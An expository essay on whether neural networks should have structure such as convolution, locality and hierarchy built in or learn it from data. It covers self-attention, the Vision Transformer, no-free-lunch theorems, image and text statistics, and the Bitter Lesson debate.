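# Built-in structure or learning from data: convolution, locality and hierarchy in models of images and long sequences

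## What convolution, attention and hierarchy assume about data

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which it learns from examples during training. The designer chooses the rest beforehand, most importantly the architecture, which determines which parts of the input each unit of the network reads and which units share weights. Many architectures for images and for long sequences such as text build in assumptions about the data. A convolutional network assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and looks for the same patterns everywhere in the image. A hierarchical model combines small parts into larger ones, as words form paragraphs and paragraphs form chapters. The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, assumes much less. Its central operation, self-attention, lets every position in the input draw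 on every other, and the model must learn which positions are relevant to each other.

How much structure to build into a model depends on how many training examples the assumptions save, and on whether that saving lasts once examples and computing power are plentiful.

### Inductive bias

Examples alone never determine what a learner should conclude from them. In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, Gordon and desJardins (1995) describe a learner that must predict which toy blocks will stay put on a table. It has seen a small blue cube stay and a small red sphere roll off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations, but they give different predictions for a blue sphere. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Gordon and desJardins start from Mitchell's 1980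 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learners perform equally well when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. A bias can therefore help only if it suits the problems the learner is given.

Some biases are hard constraints, which remove functions from the set the network can express, so it cannot learn them from any amount of data. Others are soft preferences, which leave every function available but make some less likely outcomes of training. Gordon and desJardins made nearly the same distinction between "representational" bias, which defines the set of hypotheses, and "procedural" bias, which determines the order in which the learner reaches them. They call a representational bias "correct" if the set it leaves contains the right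 answer. Any hard constraint risks excluding that answer, but it leaves a smaller set, which takes fewer examples to narrow down.

Curve fitting is a simple example of the difference. A designer who expects a simple curve can impose a hard constraint by allowing only parabolas, or can allow polynomials up to the fifteenth order and add a penalty that rises with the order of each term, so that the curve bends only as much as it must to fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, tried both on three regression problems with training sets of different sizes. At every size, the penalised fifteenth-order polynomial did as well as or better than both the parabola and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial. Wilson concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Polynomials in one variable are an easy test of that claim, because the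 right penalty is simple to write down.

### From a million weights to nine

Take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels and a layer that turns it into another 32-by-32 grid of numbers. Write xⱼ for the value of input pixel j and zᵢ for output i, with both indices running over all 1,024 positions. A general linear layer computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

and, as *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) sets out, the layers that concern image recognition differ only in what they demand of the weights wᵢⱼ.

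A fully connected layer assumes nothing about how its inputs are arranged. Every output has its own weight for every input, so a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. (This count and the next two ignore the edges of the image and the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs.) Nothing in the layer marks two pixels as neighbours, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way, both before training and at test time, would not affect how well it learns.

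In a locally connected layer, each output reads only the 3-by-3 block of pixels around its position, and all its other weights are zero. That leaves 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 weights. The layer assumes locality, meaning that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. Each position still has its own nine weights, so the layer can detect a vertical edge in one corner and a patch of grey in another.

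A convolutional layer uses the same nine weights at every position, so each weight depends only on the offset between output and input, and wᵢⱼ becomes wᵢ₋ⱼ. This weight sharing reduces the number of weights to nine. Practitioners call the nine weights a kernel or filter, and they call the grid of outputs a feature map because it shows where the kernel's pattern appears in the image. Layers used in practice apply many kernels in parallel, so they have more weights.

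Both steps are hard constraints. A fully connected layer becomes a convolution if 1,039,360 of its weights are zero and the remaining 9,216 form nine groups of 1,024 equal weights. Wilson describes a soft version that keeps the fully connected layer but adds one penalty on the size of the weights that a convolution lacks and another on the differences between weights that a convolution would share. As the penalties grow stronger, the layer approaches an exact convolution. Wilson calls this recipe naive and points to residual pathway priors, a more practical method that Finzi and colleagues published in 2021. In their tests, a soft bias towards a symmetry often worked as well as a hard constraint when the data had the symmetry exactly, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

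### Shifts, receptive fields and stages

Weight sharing gives a convolutional layer translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. If the image moves by s positions, xⱼ₋ₛ takes the place of xⱼ, and output i becomes Σⱼ wᵢ₋ⱼ xⱼ₋ₛ, which was previously output i − s. If a digit moves three pixels to the right, so does its trace on the feature map. Invariance means that the output does not change at all. An equivariant network becomes invariant by discarding position at the end, for instance by summing a feature map over all its positions. Many convolutional networks finish with a fully connected layer instead and can still treat the left and right of an image differently.

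A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. With 3-by-3 kernels, this region is 3 pixels wide after one layer. Stacking layers widens it, because each unit in the second layer takes input from nine units in the first, and each of those takes input from nine pixels. The receptive field is 5 pixels wide after two layers and 2L + 1 after L layers, so it takes 16 layers before every pixel in a 32-by-32 image can affect a unit in the middle.

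Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. A pooling layer replaces each small block of a feature map, usually 2 by 2, with one number, such as the average or the maximum, which halves the grid in each direction. A 3-by-3 kernel on the halved grid then spans twice as many of the original pixels in each direction. Four convolutions with a pooling layer after each of the first three have a receptive field 38 pixels wide, while the grid shrinks from 32 by 32 to 4 by 4. Hierarchy here means processing in stages, for both images and text, where each stage works on fewer and larger units than the one before. In hierarchical models of text, the larger unit is a chunk, a run of neighbouring inputs that the model compresses into one.

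Pooling also weakens the translation equivariance that weight sharing provides. When pooling halves the grid, only shifts by an even number of pixels move the output by whole steps. A one-pixel shift falls between grid points and can change the output values. In 2023, Gruver and colleagues found that some trained image transformers are, surprisingly, more translation equivariant than convolutional networks, which Wilson attributes to this kind of aliasing. Even a hard constraint on each layer does not guarantee equivariance for the whole network.

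*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) combined locality, shared weights and stages. Its design followed Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, in which cells at higher stages respond to more complicated features over wider areas. An earlier network of Fukushima's had treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. The Neocognitron arranged feature-detecting "S-cells" in planes, and all the cells in a plane applied the same input weights at different positions. Each "C-cell" above them responded strongly if at least one S-cell in its area did, so a small shift in the pattern made little difference. The network learned without labels. Training strengthened the connections of the cell in a plane that responded most strongly to a pattern, and made the same change to every other cell in that plane. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses develop this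 way.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept much the same arrangement and trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the error on labelled examples. Their network read digits from zip codes on US mail. They argued that a fully connected network able to do the task would have far too many parameters to generalise, and that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others. They justified pooling on the grounds that higher-level features need less precise location and that a coarser grid makes the network less sensitive to distortion. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights, and it misread 3.4% of the test digits. It was a trimmed version of a network with four times as many free parameters, described in the group's earlier paper, *Backpropagation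 Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989).

### Self-attention

In all the layers so far, training fixes the weights between positions once and for all. Self-attention computes them afresh for each input. Let the input be a sequence of vectors x₁ to xₙ, one for each word of a text or each piece of an image. Three learned matrices Q, K and V turn every vector into a query, a key and a value, and the layer then computes

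sᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼV)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The score sᵢⱼ measures how well the key at position j matches the query at position i. The exponential formula, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Output yᵢ is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. A layer normally runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and combines their results.

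*Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) notes that the projections Q, K and V are the same at every position. Self-attention therefore shares weights, and the number of weights does not depend on the length of the input. The mixing shares aᵢⱼ, however, vary with the content, so *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) treats self-attention as a convolution whose kernel changes with the input.

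The formula does not take into account which inputs are neighbours. Shuffling the input vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, so plain self-attention gives "dog" the same output vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". This is arguably a stronger symmetry than that of convolution, since a shift (with wrap-around at the edges) is one kind of shuffle. It is far too strong for most data, so practical models add information about position. An absolute encoding adds to each input vector a vector that represents its place in the sequence. A relative encoding adds to the score sᵢⱼ a term that depends only on the offset between i and j. Relative encodings preserve translation equivariance, apart from edge effects, but absolute encodings do not, because an object that moves gets different position vectors.

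The Vision Transformer (ViT) applies this machinery to images with few changes. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. They flatten each patch into a list of numbers, map it to a vector with one learned matrix, add a learned position vector and feed the sequence to a standard transformer. Using patches instead of pixels reduces computation because attention compares every position with every other. A 32-by-32 image cut into 4-by-4 patches becomes a sequence of 64, which needs 4,096 scores per head, while its 1,024 separate pixels would need 1,048,576.

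The ViT keeps some assumptions about images. It takes in the pixels of each patch together and applies the same matrix to every patch. Between attention layers, a small network processes each patch's vector separately, again with shared weights. But the position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are adjacent, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues emphasise that the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. Its results depended heavily on pretraining (training on a large general dataset before the task of interest).

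### Two assumptions, four layers

Locality and weight sharing are separate decisions, and a layer can have either without the other.

| | Own weights at each position | Same weights at every position |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads the whole input** | Fully connected | Self-attention |
| **Reads a small neighbourhood** | Locally connected | Convolutional |

The common ranking of architectures by inductive bias, from convolution through the transformer to the fully connected network, is misleading. As the table shows, self-attention and the locally connected layer each relax a different assumption of convolution, and they suit different data. In text, a word means much the same on page 3 as on page 300, so shared weights are a good assumption, but a pronoun may refer to a name many sentences back, so strict locality is a bad one. Passport photographs are closer to the reverse. Eyes and mouth are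 local features, and each always appears in the same part of the frame, so a detector for eyes is of little use at the bottom of the picture. Attention can also be local. The HaloNet models of *Scaling Local Self-Attention* restrict each pixel's attention to a window around it, which puts them in the convolutional cell of the table.

The number of weights an assumption removes is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the 32-by-32 example, locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and sharing cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. But *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) reports that locality improved accuracy much more than sharing did on three standard collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), based on a comparison of fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks. Images in these collections mostly show their object near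 the centre, so the results probably understate how much sharing helps on images where the object's position varies more. On some tasks, sharing adds nothing. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) gives one example, detecting a short pattern in a long input, where locally connected networks have the same kind of learning guarantee as convolutional ones.

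### Expressing a convolution and learning one

A self-attention layer can exactly reproduce any convolution with a K-by-K kernel if it has K² heads (nine for a 3-by-3 kernel), a suitable relative position encoding, and heads wide enough for the convolution's output channels. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved this in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*.

The proof assigns each head one of the nine offsets. Let δ be the offset from the query position to the key position, and Δ the offset assigned to the head. The construction sets the content part of the score to zero and makes the rest equal to −α‖δ − Δ‖², up to a constant that softmax cancels. This score is highest where δ = Δ, and as α grows, nearly all of the head's attention goes there. At α = 46, a value that Cordonnier and colleagues suggest, each of the nearest other pixels receives about 10⁻²⁰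 of the attention. Each head therefore reads one pixel at a fixed offset, its value matrix acts as the kernel weight for that offset, and the sum over the heads is the convolution. Three numbers are enough to encode each offset, because ‖δ − Δ‖² expands into terms in ‖δ‖² and the two coordinates of δ.

So every convolution is a special case of attention with relative positions. It is also a special case of a fully connected layer, but a layer's ability to express a function is a poor guide to how many examples it needs to learn that function. Suppose that every training image shows its object in the left half, on a black background with pixel values of zero. Training changes the weight wᵢⱼ in proportion to xⱼ, so in a fully connected layer the weights that read the right half keep their random starting values. A convolutional layer learns its nine weights on the left and applies them on the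 right, even though no training object appeared there. The fully connected layer could express the same solution, but it can't learn it from these images.

A learner's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, study a simplified model in which a convolutional network over P positions generates the labels. A locally connected network can represent the same function perfectly, but when the positions are uncorrelated, it needs exactly P times as many examples as a convolutional network to follow the same course of learning.

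Cordonnier and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion, though they were less controlled. Attention that used only positions, scored as in their proof, reached 93.8% accuracy, level with the convolutional network ResNet18. Accuracy was 91.8% with a freely learned position encoding and fell to 87.1% when the scores could also depend on content, although that last model had the most weights, 29.5 million against ResNet18's 11.2 million. Cordonnier and colleagues attributed the last drop to the model being harder to train, probably because of its extra parameters, and expected that further work could close the gap. Some heads in the early layers learned to attend to single pixels at fixed offsets, as in the proof.

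The theorem also has a practical use. *ConViT* (2021) describes a Vision Transformer in which most attention layers can start training as convolutions, with each head centred on its own offset. Training can then move the heads to fit the data. Locality is a soft preference set by the starting point rather than by a penalty.

How long such a head start lasts depends on how error falls as data accumulate. Error often falls roughly as 1/nᵝ, where n is the number of examples, so a plot of error against n on logarithmic axes is a straight line. The scaling exponent β sets how steep the line is. An assumption that divides sample complexity by a constant moves the line sideways. The learner with the assumption might need a tenth of the data at every level of error, but the gap in error between it and a learner without the assumption shrinks as n grows. An assumption that raises β makes the line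 steeper, so the reduction in the data needed keeps growing. If a hard constraint is wrong for the data, error stops falling at some floor because the network cannot express the right function, and a more flexible learner can get below that floor with enough examples.

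## The case for building structure into the network

The argument for built-in structure is that no learner can generalise without preferences, and that a learner whose preferences match the particular regularities of images and text needs fewer examples. This saving is worthwhile because examples and computing power always run short somewhere.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, is the usual support for the claim that every learner needs preferences. Suppose there are m possible inputs, each with one of two labels. A learner A receives n labelled examples, where n is smaller than m, and produces a rule for labelling everything else. Its off-training-set risk is the probability that the rule mislabels an input outside the examples. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised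 learning*, every learner A satisfies

E[off-training-set risk of A] = 1/2

where the expectation averages over samples and, with equal weight, over all possible relations between inputs and labels. No learner does better than a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a simple example using bowls of oatmeal with three yes-or-no features. A strip of three pixels, each white (0) or black (1), works the same way. There are eight possible strips and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. Suppose a learner is given the labels of every strip except 110 and 111. Four labellings of that pair remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one of the four, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its average error is 1/2.

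This result depends mostly on the equal weighting. As Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995, that weighting describes a random universe in which past examples carry no information about new ones. Under it, picking the method with the worst results on held-out examples does as well as picking the one with the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that a learner's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to, and does not recommend equal weighting as a description of the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim, which needs no average, that any learner working from data alone does badly on some problem on which another learner does well.

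The weaker statement is enough for the argument, but it doesn't show that the preference must be specific to images, be strong, or be built into the architecture. Goldblum and colleagues, for instance, reply that a general preference for simplicity may help a great deal.

A general preference for smooth functions is not enough to learn from images. In *Geometric Deep Learning*, Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that assumes only that small changes in the input cause small changes in the output. If an input consists of d numbers, splitting the range of each number in half divides the space of inputs into 2ᵈ regions. A smooth function can have a bump or a dip in each region independently, so the learner needs examples from most of them. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 1,024, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ regions. Fully connected networks can learn from far fewer examples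 if the answer depends on only a few weighted sums of the pixels, but Bronstein and colleagues consider that unrealistic for most real tasks.

### Regularities in images

Real photographs occupy a tiny and peculiar part of the space of possible images. In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park and analysed the logarithm of each pixel's brightness. They averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and so on up to 32 by 32, which is like zooming out. Batterman and Woodward (2025) report the main result in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. After the contrasts were rescaled to a common spread, their distribution had the same shape at every block size.

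The power spectrum, which measures how much of the variation in an image comes from coarse patterns and how much from fine ones, followed

S(k) = A / k²⁻ᶯ

where k is the spatial frequency (higher for finer patterns), A is a constant and η was 0.19. Turning every pixel pure black or pure white changed η only to 0.20. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a similar slope, close to −2, for 12,000 patches from a different photograph collection.

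*Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) gives the equivalent law for pairs of pixels. The correlation between two pixels a distance q apart falls as q⁻ᶯ. With η = 0.19, doubling the distance lowers the correlation by only 12%, and increasing the distance a hundredfold still leaves about 42% of the correlation.

Ruderman explained the law with a model in which cardboard cut-outs, each a random shade of grey, fall at random places and partly cover earlier ones. Two pixels on the same cut-out have the same shade, while the shades of pixels on different cut-outs are unrelated. The correlation at a given distance is therefore proportional to the chance that both pixels lie on one object, and that chance follows a power law if the apparent sizes of objects do. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* argues that overlap, which some researchers had credited instead, is neither necessary nor sufficient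 for the law.

These measurements support locality, because a pixel's neighbours are the pixels most likely to belong to the same object. They also favour processing in stages, because correlations persist over long distances and a coarsened image has much the same statistics as the original. A network can therefore reasonably apply similar layers at successive scales.

The link to recognition is less direct. Batterman and Woodward argue that correlations between pairs of pixels can help to tell whether two pixels belong to the same object, but that distinguishing a dog from a cat takes correlations among larger groups. Those correlations are much weaker. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003) estimated that correlations between pairs produce a redundancy of 50% in natural images, and that triples add only 4%.

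### Why a hierarchy leaves long correlations in text

For text, the comparable measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one symbol provides about another. If X and Y are the symbols at two positions, it is

I(X, Y) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

summed over all pairs of symbols a and b. It is zero when the symbols are independent. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured it at increasing distances in Wikipedia, a French corpus and articles from the magazine Slate. In all of them it fell roughly as a power of the distance.

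A Markov chain, which chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before, can't produce this. Anything that one symbol implies about a distant one has to pass through every symbol in between, and each step weakens it. In a typical chain, the probabilities t steps after a known symbol differ from their long-run values by an amount proportional to λᵗ, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities and has a size below 1. Mutual information is proportional to the square of this difference when the difference is small, so it decays exponentially, as λ²ᵗ. Giving the chain a much longer memory is impractical, because with an alphabet of four letters and a memory of 1,000 symbols, the table would need more than 10⁶⁰² entries.

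Lin and Tegmark compared the chain with a simple grammar that grows a text as a tree. It starts with one symbol, replaces it with q new ones whose probabilities depend on it, and repeats this for each new symbol. Two symbols τ places apart in the finished text usually have a common ancestor about log_q τ generations up, so the path between them through the tree has only about 2 log_q τ steps. Information still decays exponentially along the path, but the path grows so slowly that the result is a power law:

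q^(−γ · 2 log_q τ) = τ^(−2γ)

where γ sets the loss per step. Suppose each step preserves 80% of the information, and take two symbols 1,024 places apart. In a chain, about 10⁻⁹⁹ of the information survives. In a tree that branches in two, the path has 20 steps and 1.2% survives.

A tree can therefore explain the slow decay, but the decay doesn't prove that there is a tree, let alone one whose levels are sentences, paragraphs and chapters. Lin and Tegmark found similar curves in a human chromosome and a Bach partita. They also noted that the long-range information seemed to come mostly from web-style markup in the Wikipedia sample and from poems in the French one.

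Another of Lin and Tegmark's experiments weakens the case for building the tree in. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads one character at a time and carries a running memory, on Wikipedia without giving it any grammar. In the text it generated, the mutual information between characters decayed with distance roughly as a power law. The slope was similar to that of real Wikipedia, but there was significantly less information at long distances. Lin and Tegmark suggest that layers which forget at different rates can act much like the levels of a tree.

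### How a matching assumption saves examples

Suppose that sliding a pattern along the three-pixel strip, with wrap-around, never changes its label. Then 110 must have the same label as 011, which the learner already knows. The learner has to guess only the label of 111, so the average error falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The eight strips form four families of shifted copies, and one example determines the label of its whole family. This leaves 16 possible labellings instead of 256.

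Le Cun and colleagues reasoned the same way in 1989. They wrote that good generalisation required an architecture containing "a certain amount of a priori knowledge about the problem", and aimed to use as few free parameters as possible without reducing the network's computational power too much. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) had already reported simulations on one test problem in which narrower receptive fields systematically improved generalisation.

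Bronstein, Bruna, Cohen and Veličković turned this kind of reasoning into a general programme called geometric deep learning. They modelled it on Felix Klein's Erlangen Programme of 1872, which classified geometries by the transformations that leave their properties unchanged. The designer starts from the transformations that should not affect the network's answer, called symmetries, and derives the layers from them.

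Weight sharing makes a linear layer translation equivariant, and conversely, every translation equivariant linear layer is a convolution. On a row of positions that wraps around, a layer with weights wᵢⱼ is equivariant only if moving both indices by one place leaves the weight unchanged, so wᵢⱼ can depend only on i − j, which makes the layer a convolution.

Other symmetries lead to other layers. A set has no order, so a layer for sets should be equivariant to every reordering of its elements. If each element is a single number, a linear layer with this property has two free weights, one for the element itself and one for the average of all the elements. A shift-equivariant linear layer on 1,024 positions has 1,024 free weights.

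A shift-equivariant kernel could still cover the whole image, which would take 1,024 weights. Reducing these to the nine weights of a 3-by-3 kernel requires a further assumption, that a network can compute local interactions first, summarise them on a coarser grid, and compute the answer from the summary with little loss. Bronstein and colleagues call this scale separation.

The full design alternates equivariant linear layers with nonlinear steps and pooling. It discards position only at the end, because a linear layer that discarded position at the start could pass on just the image's average colour.

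Bronstein and colleagues accept that exact symmetry is an idealisation. When two objects in a video move in different directions, for example, no single shift turns one frame into the next. They therefore require only that the output change by no more than a constant times the distortion, where an exact shift counts as zero distortion. This requirement is another argument for local filters. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves that each span the whole picture. Shifting the image does not change the strengths of those waves, but even a slight stretch can change them a lot. The outputs of local filters at several scales move with the stretched image, apart from an error proportional to the stretch.

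### Where examples run short

The most emphatic claims that the saving matters come from physics. In a Twitter exchange that Nielsen quotes, the physicist Kyle Cranmer discussed lattice field theory, which represents physical fields on a grid of points. He called its problems "~hopeless with traditional deep learning" until researchers enforce the symmetries. Cranmer suggested that learning without them might take exponentially more data and computing power, but put a question mark after "exponentially". Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and credited rapid progress in protein folding and molecular dynamics to the same combination of learning and domain knowledge. These are experts' impressions, and they come from fields where the symmetries are unusually well understood.

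Supporters of built-in structure disagree about how long it will be needed. At a Stanford debate that See (2018) moderated and summarised, the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets systems learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. Yann LeCun, the lead author of the 1989 digit papers, called it a "necessary evil". He argued that any structural assumption is wrong for some of the data, and that convolutional networks themselves might be obsolete within ten years. He thought a similar network without the constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. On that view, the constraints are still useful when training time is limited.

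### Sentences, paragraphs and chapters

Manning also argued that language is fundamentally recursive, with phrases inside phrases, and that architectures for language should be recursive too. The same reasoning extends to whole documents. Readers use sentences, paragraphs and chapters to follow a book, and full stops, blank lines and headings mark most of the boundaries. A model given these levels does not need training examples to learn them.

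It also needs less computation. A book of 100,000 words, with 20 words to a sentence, five sentences to a paragraph and 40 paragraphs to a chapter, has 25 chapters. Self-attention over all the words needs 10¹⁰ scores per head. If words attend only within their sentence, sentences within their paragraph, paragraphs within their chapter, and chapters to each other, the total is about 2.07 million, nearly 5,000 times fewer. Two words at opposite ends of the book are then a few levels apart, as in Lin and Tegmark's tree.

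The drawback is that information passing between distant words is compressed along the way and can be lost. If a character's exact words in chapter 2 matter in chapter 20, the summaries of the sentence, the paragraph and the chapter must all preserve them. Manning acknowledged that the right structural assumptions are hard to find and do not always improve results, and the recursive neural network, which builds in the nesting of phrases, has had mixed success.

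### What would count against built-in structure

If the argument for built-in structure is correct, a network without the right assumptions should need more examples to reach the same accuracy as one that has them. The argument would be weaker if careful comparisons found no such gap, or if generic networks learned the same structure from modest amounts of data. If the gap closes at the scale people use in practice, the argument holds only for smaller problems.

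An assumption can also be wrong. If the task on the three-pixel strip is to report whether the leftmost pixel is black, 011 and 101 need different labels although one is a shifted copy of the other, so no shift-invariant rule can fit even the training examples. Choosing the symmetry takes knowledge of the task. Bronstein and colleagues note that flipping a microscope image of tissue is harmless, but flipping a road sign can change its meaning.

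Assumptions that are nearly right are harder to judge. Photographs usually have the sky at the top, so they are not equally likely after a vertical shift. This may not matter for deciding whether a photograph contains a dog, because the label can stay the same wherever the dog is, even if some positions are rare. It matters more when position is evidence for the label. Suppose a plain blue patch is sky 90% of the time in the top half of a picture and water 90% of the time in the bottom half, and that such patches are equally common in both halves. A classifier that uses the patch's position is wrong 10% of the time. One that uses only the patch's contents and applies the same rule everywhere is wrong half the time. More data will not help it, but a wider receptive field might if it includes the horizon.

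Ruderman's correlations can't show how common such cases are, because they average over every position in the image and so hide any difference between top and bottom.

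## The case for learning structure from data

A designer who shares weights across a photograph has to guess how often position helps predict the label. A flexible network can learn this from the photographs, along with regularities that no designer thought of. People who favour learning structure from data mostly accept that good assumptions help a model learn from few examples. But they expect the assumptions to help less, or even to hurt performance, as data and computing power get cheaper.

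### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of this view is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton gives four historical cases. In chess, most researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with deep networks.

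Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Building in an expert's knowledge gives a quick improvement, but later this "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", partly because the knowledge complicates the method and makes it worse at using extra computation. General methods keep improving as computation grows, and Sutton names two, search and learning, that seem to do so without limit.

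Sutton counts convolution among the methods that succeeded, writing that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But his essay later lists simple ideas about space and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, and convolution is a simple idea about both. The difference may be one of degree. In 2019, convolution was about the least structure that gave good results on images, and the trend Sutton describes is a reason to expect something with even less to replace it. One participant in an online discussion had long cited convolution as one of the few hand-made priors (preferences that a model brings to a task before seeing its data) that large-scale learning still needed. The Vision Transformer paper's conclusion that large-scale training outweighs inductive bias changed that person's mind.

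Sutton's four cases are weak evidence for a general law, since he chose them himself. Most of the losing methods also encoded detailed expertise, such as chess strategy, which is much more specific than locality. Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The history supports at most the soft reading.

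Even chess is now a less clear-cut example. Leela, which started with only the rules and learned by playing on a huge scale, became the best chess program in the world. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), the team behind the conventional program Stockfish then trained a network hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela model, put it inside their efficient search program, and beat Leela. Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, so this result counts against ever-larger learned models more than against computation.

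### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, starting with convolution. People designed convolutional networks to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought it pedantic to make a network learn this ability too, and predicted that doing so would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude".

Brooks's broader complaint was that human work had moved to other parts of building the system. People still designed the architecture and training procedure, and they collected and labelled the examples. Brooks described a convolutional network that read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and people recognise a surface's colour under different lighting. A future training set might teach a network the same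 skill, but Brooks argued that people who assemble such a set build in knowledge just as much as people who design a colour-processing stage. He thought a fair comparison should count all the human ingenuity, money and energy that each approach uses. He added that progress in chips was slowing and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain.

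Sutton could accept most of this and still answer that where human effort goes matters. A hand-designed colour stage helps only with colour, and it does not improve as computers do. A network can learn about colour, texture and shape together from a larger collection of photographs, and a bigger network can learn more from the same collection. If many users start from one pretrained network, they also don't each have to train a network to learn about shifts. Experiments can test Brooks's "many orders of magnitude" by measuring how much extra data and computation a network needs without convolution.

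Large language models do not clearly support either side. They learn the structure of language without a grammar, but people wrote the text they learn from, and Rogers asks whose knowledge this is. Sutton does not count them as a vindication. According to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he thinks they are a dead end. In the interview, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that they have no "ground truth" because they do not predict what will happen next in the world and then check the prediction. Patel disagreed, pointing out that a model can predict what a user will say.

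### Biases that wash out

The writer Gwern has made a more specific prediction about architecture. He thinks that hugely better architectures than today's exist, but that the current ones are closely related and their inductive biases stop mattering at scales people can already afford. He defines those scales loosely, with a range from millions to billions of dollars. The prediction applies only if signals can pass forward through all the layers, and training corrections can pass back, without growing out of control or fading away. On this account, deep fully connected networks did badly for years because they were hard to train, and they mainly needed normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range.

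Gwern's bibliography of such networks, the *'MLP NN' directory*, calls them "a possible future Bitter Lesson". (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, or fully connected network.) He also points out that self-attention takes a shrinking share of the computation as transformers grow. The small networks that process each position separately account for about 40% of the computation at GPT-2's size and 80% at GPT-3's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those small networks share their weights across positions and can't move information between them, so attention may be indispensable even when it takes a small share of the computation.

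A better test is to scale up a network with no built-in assumptions about images. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) did this and reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As compute grew, the best way to use it for these networks favoured extra examples more than it does for other architectures, as one would expect if they have more to learn from data. A critic of Gwern objected that EfficientNet, an ordinary convolutional network, was about twice as efficient in computation, and that its lead grew with image resolution. Gwern replied that a more general architecture should be expected to start behind and should be judged by how fast its error falls with scale. This answers the objection about the factor of two but not the one about resolution, because people who scale up image models often want larger images too.

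### One simple learner for many domains

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out a general-purpose learner, since every learner scores the same when averaged over all possible labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that almost none of those labellings resemble real data. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a string of n bits chosen at random,

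P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

so the chance of being able to shorten it by even 100 bits is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻³⁰. Real datasets are far more compressible than that.

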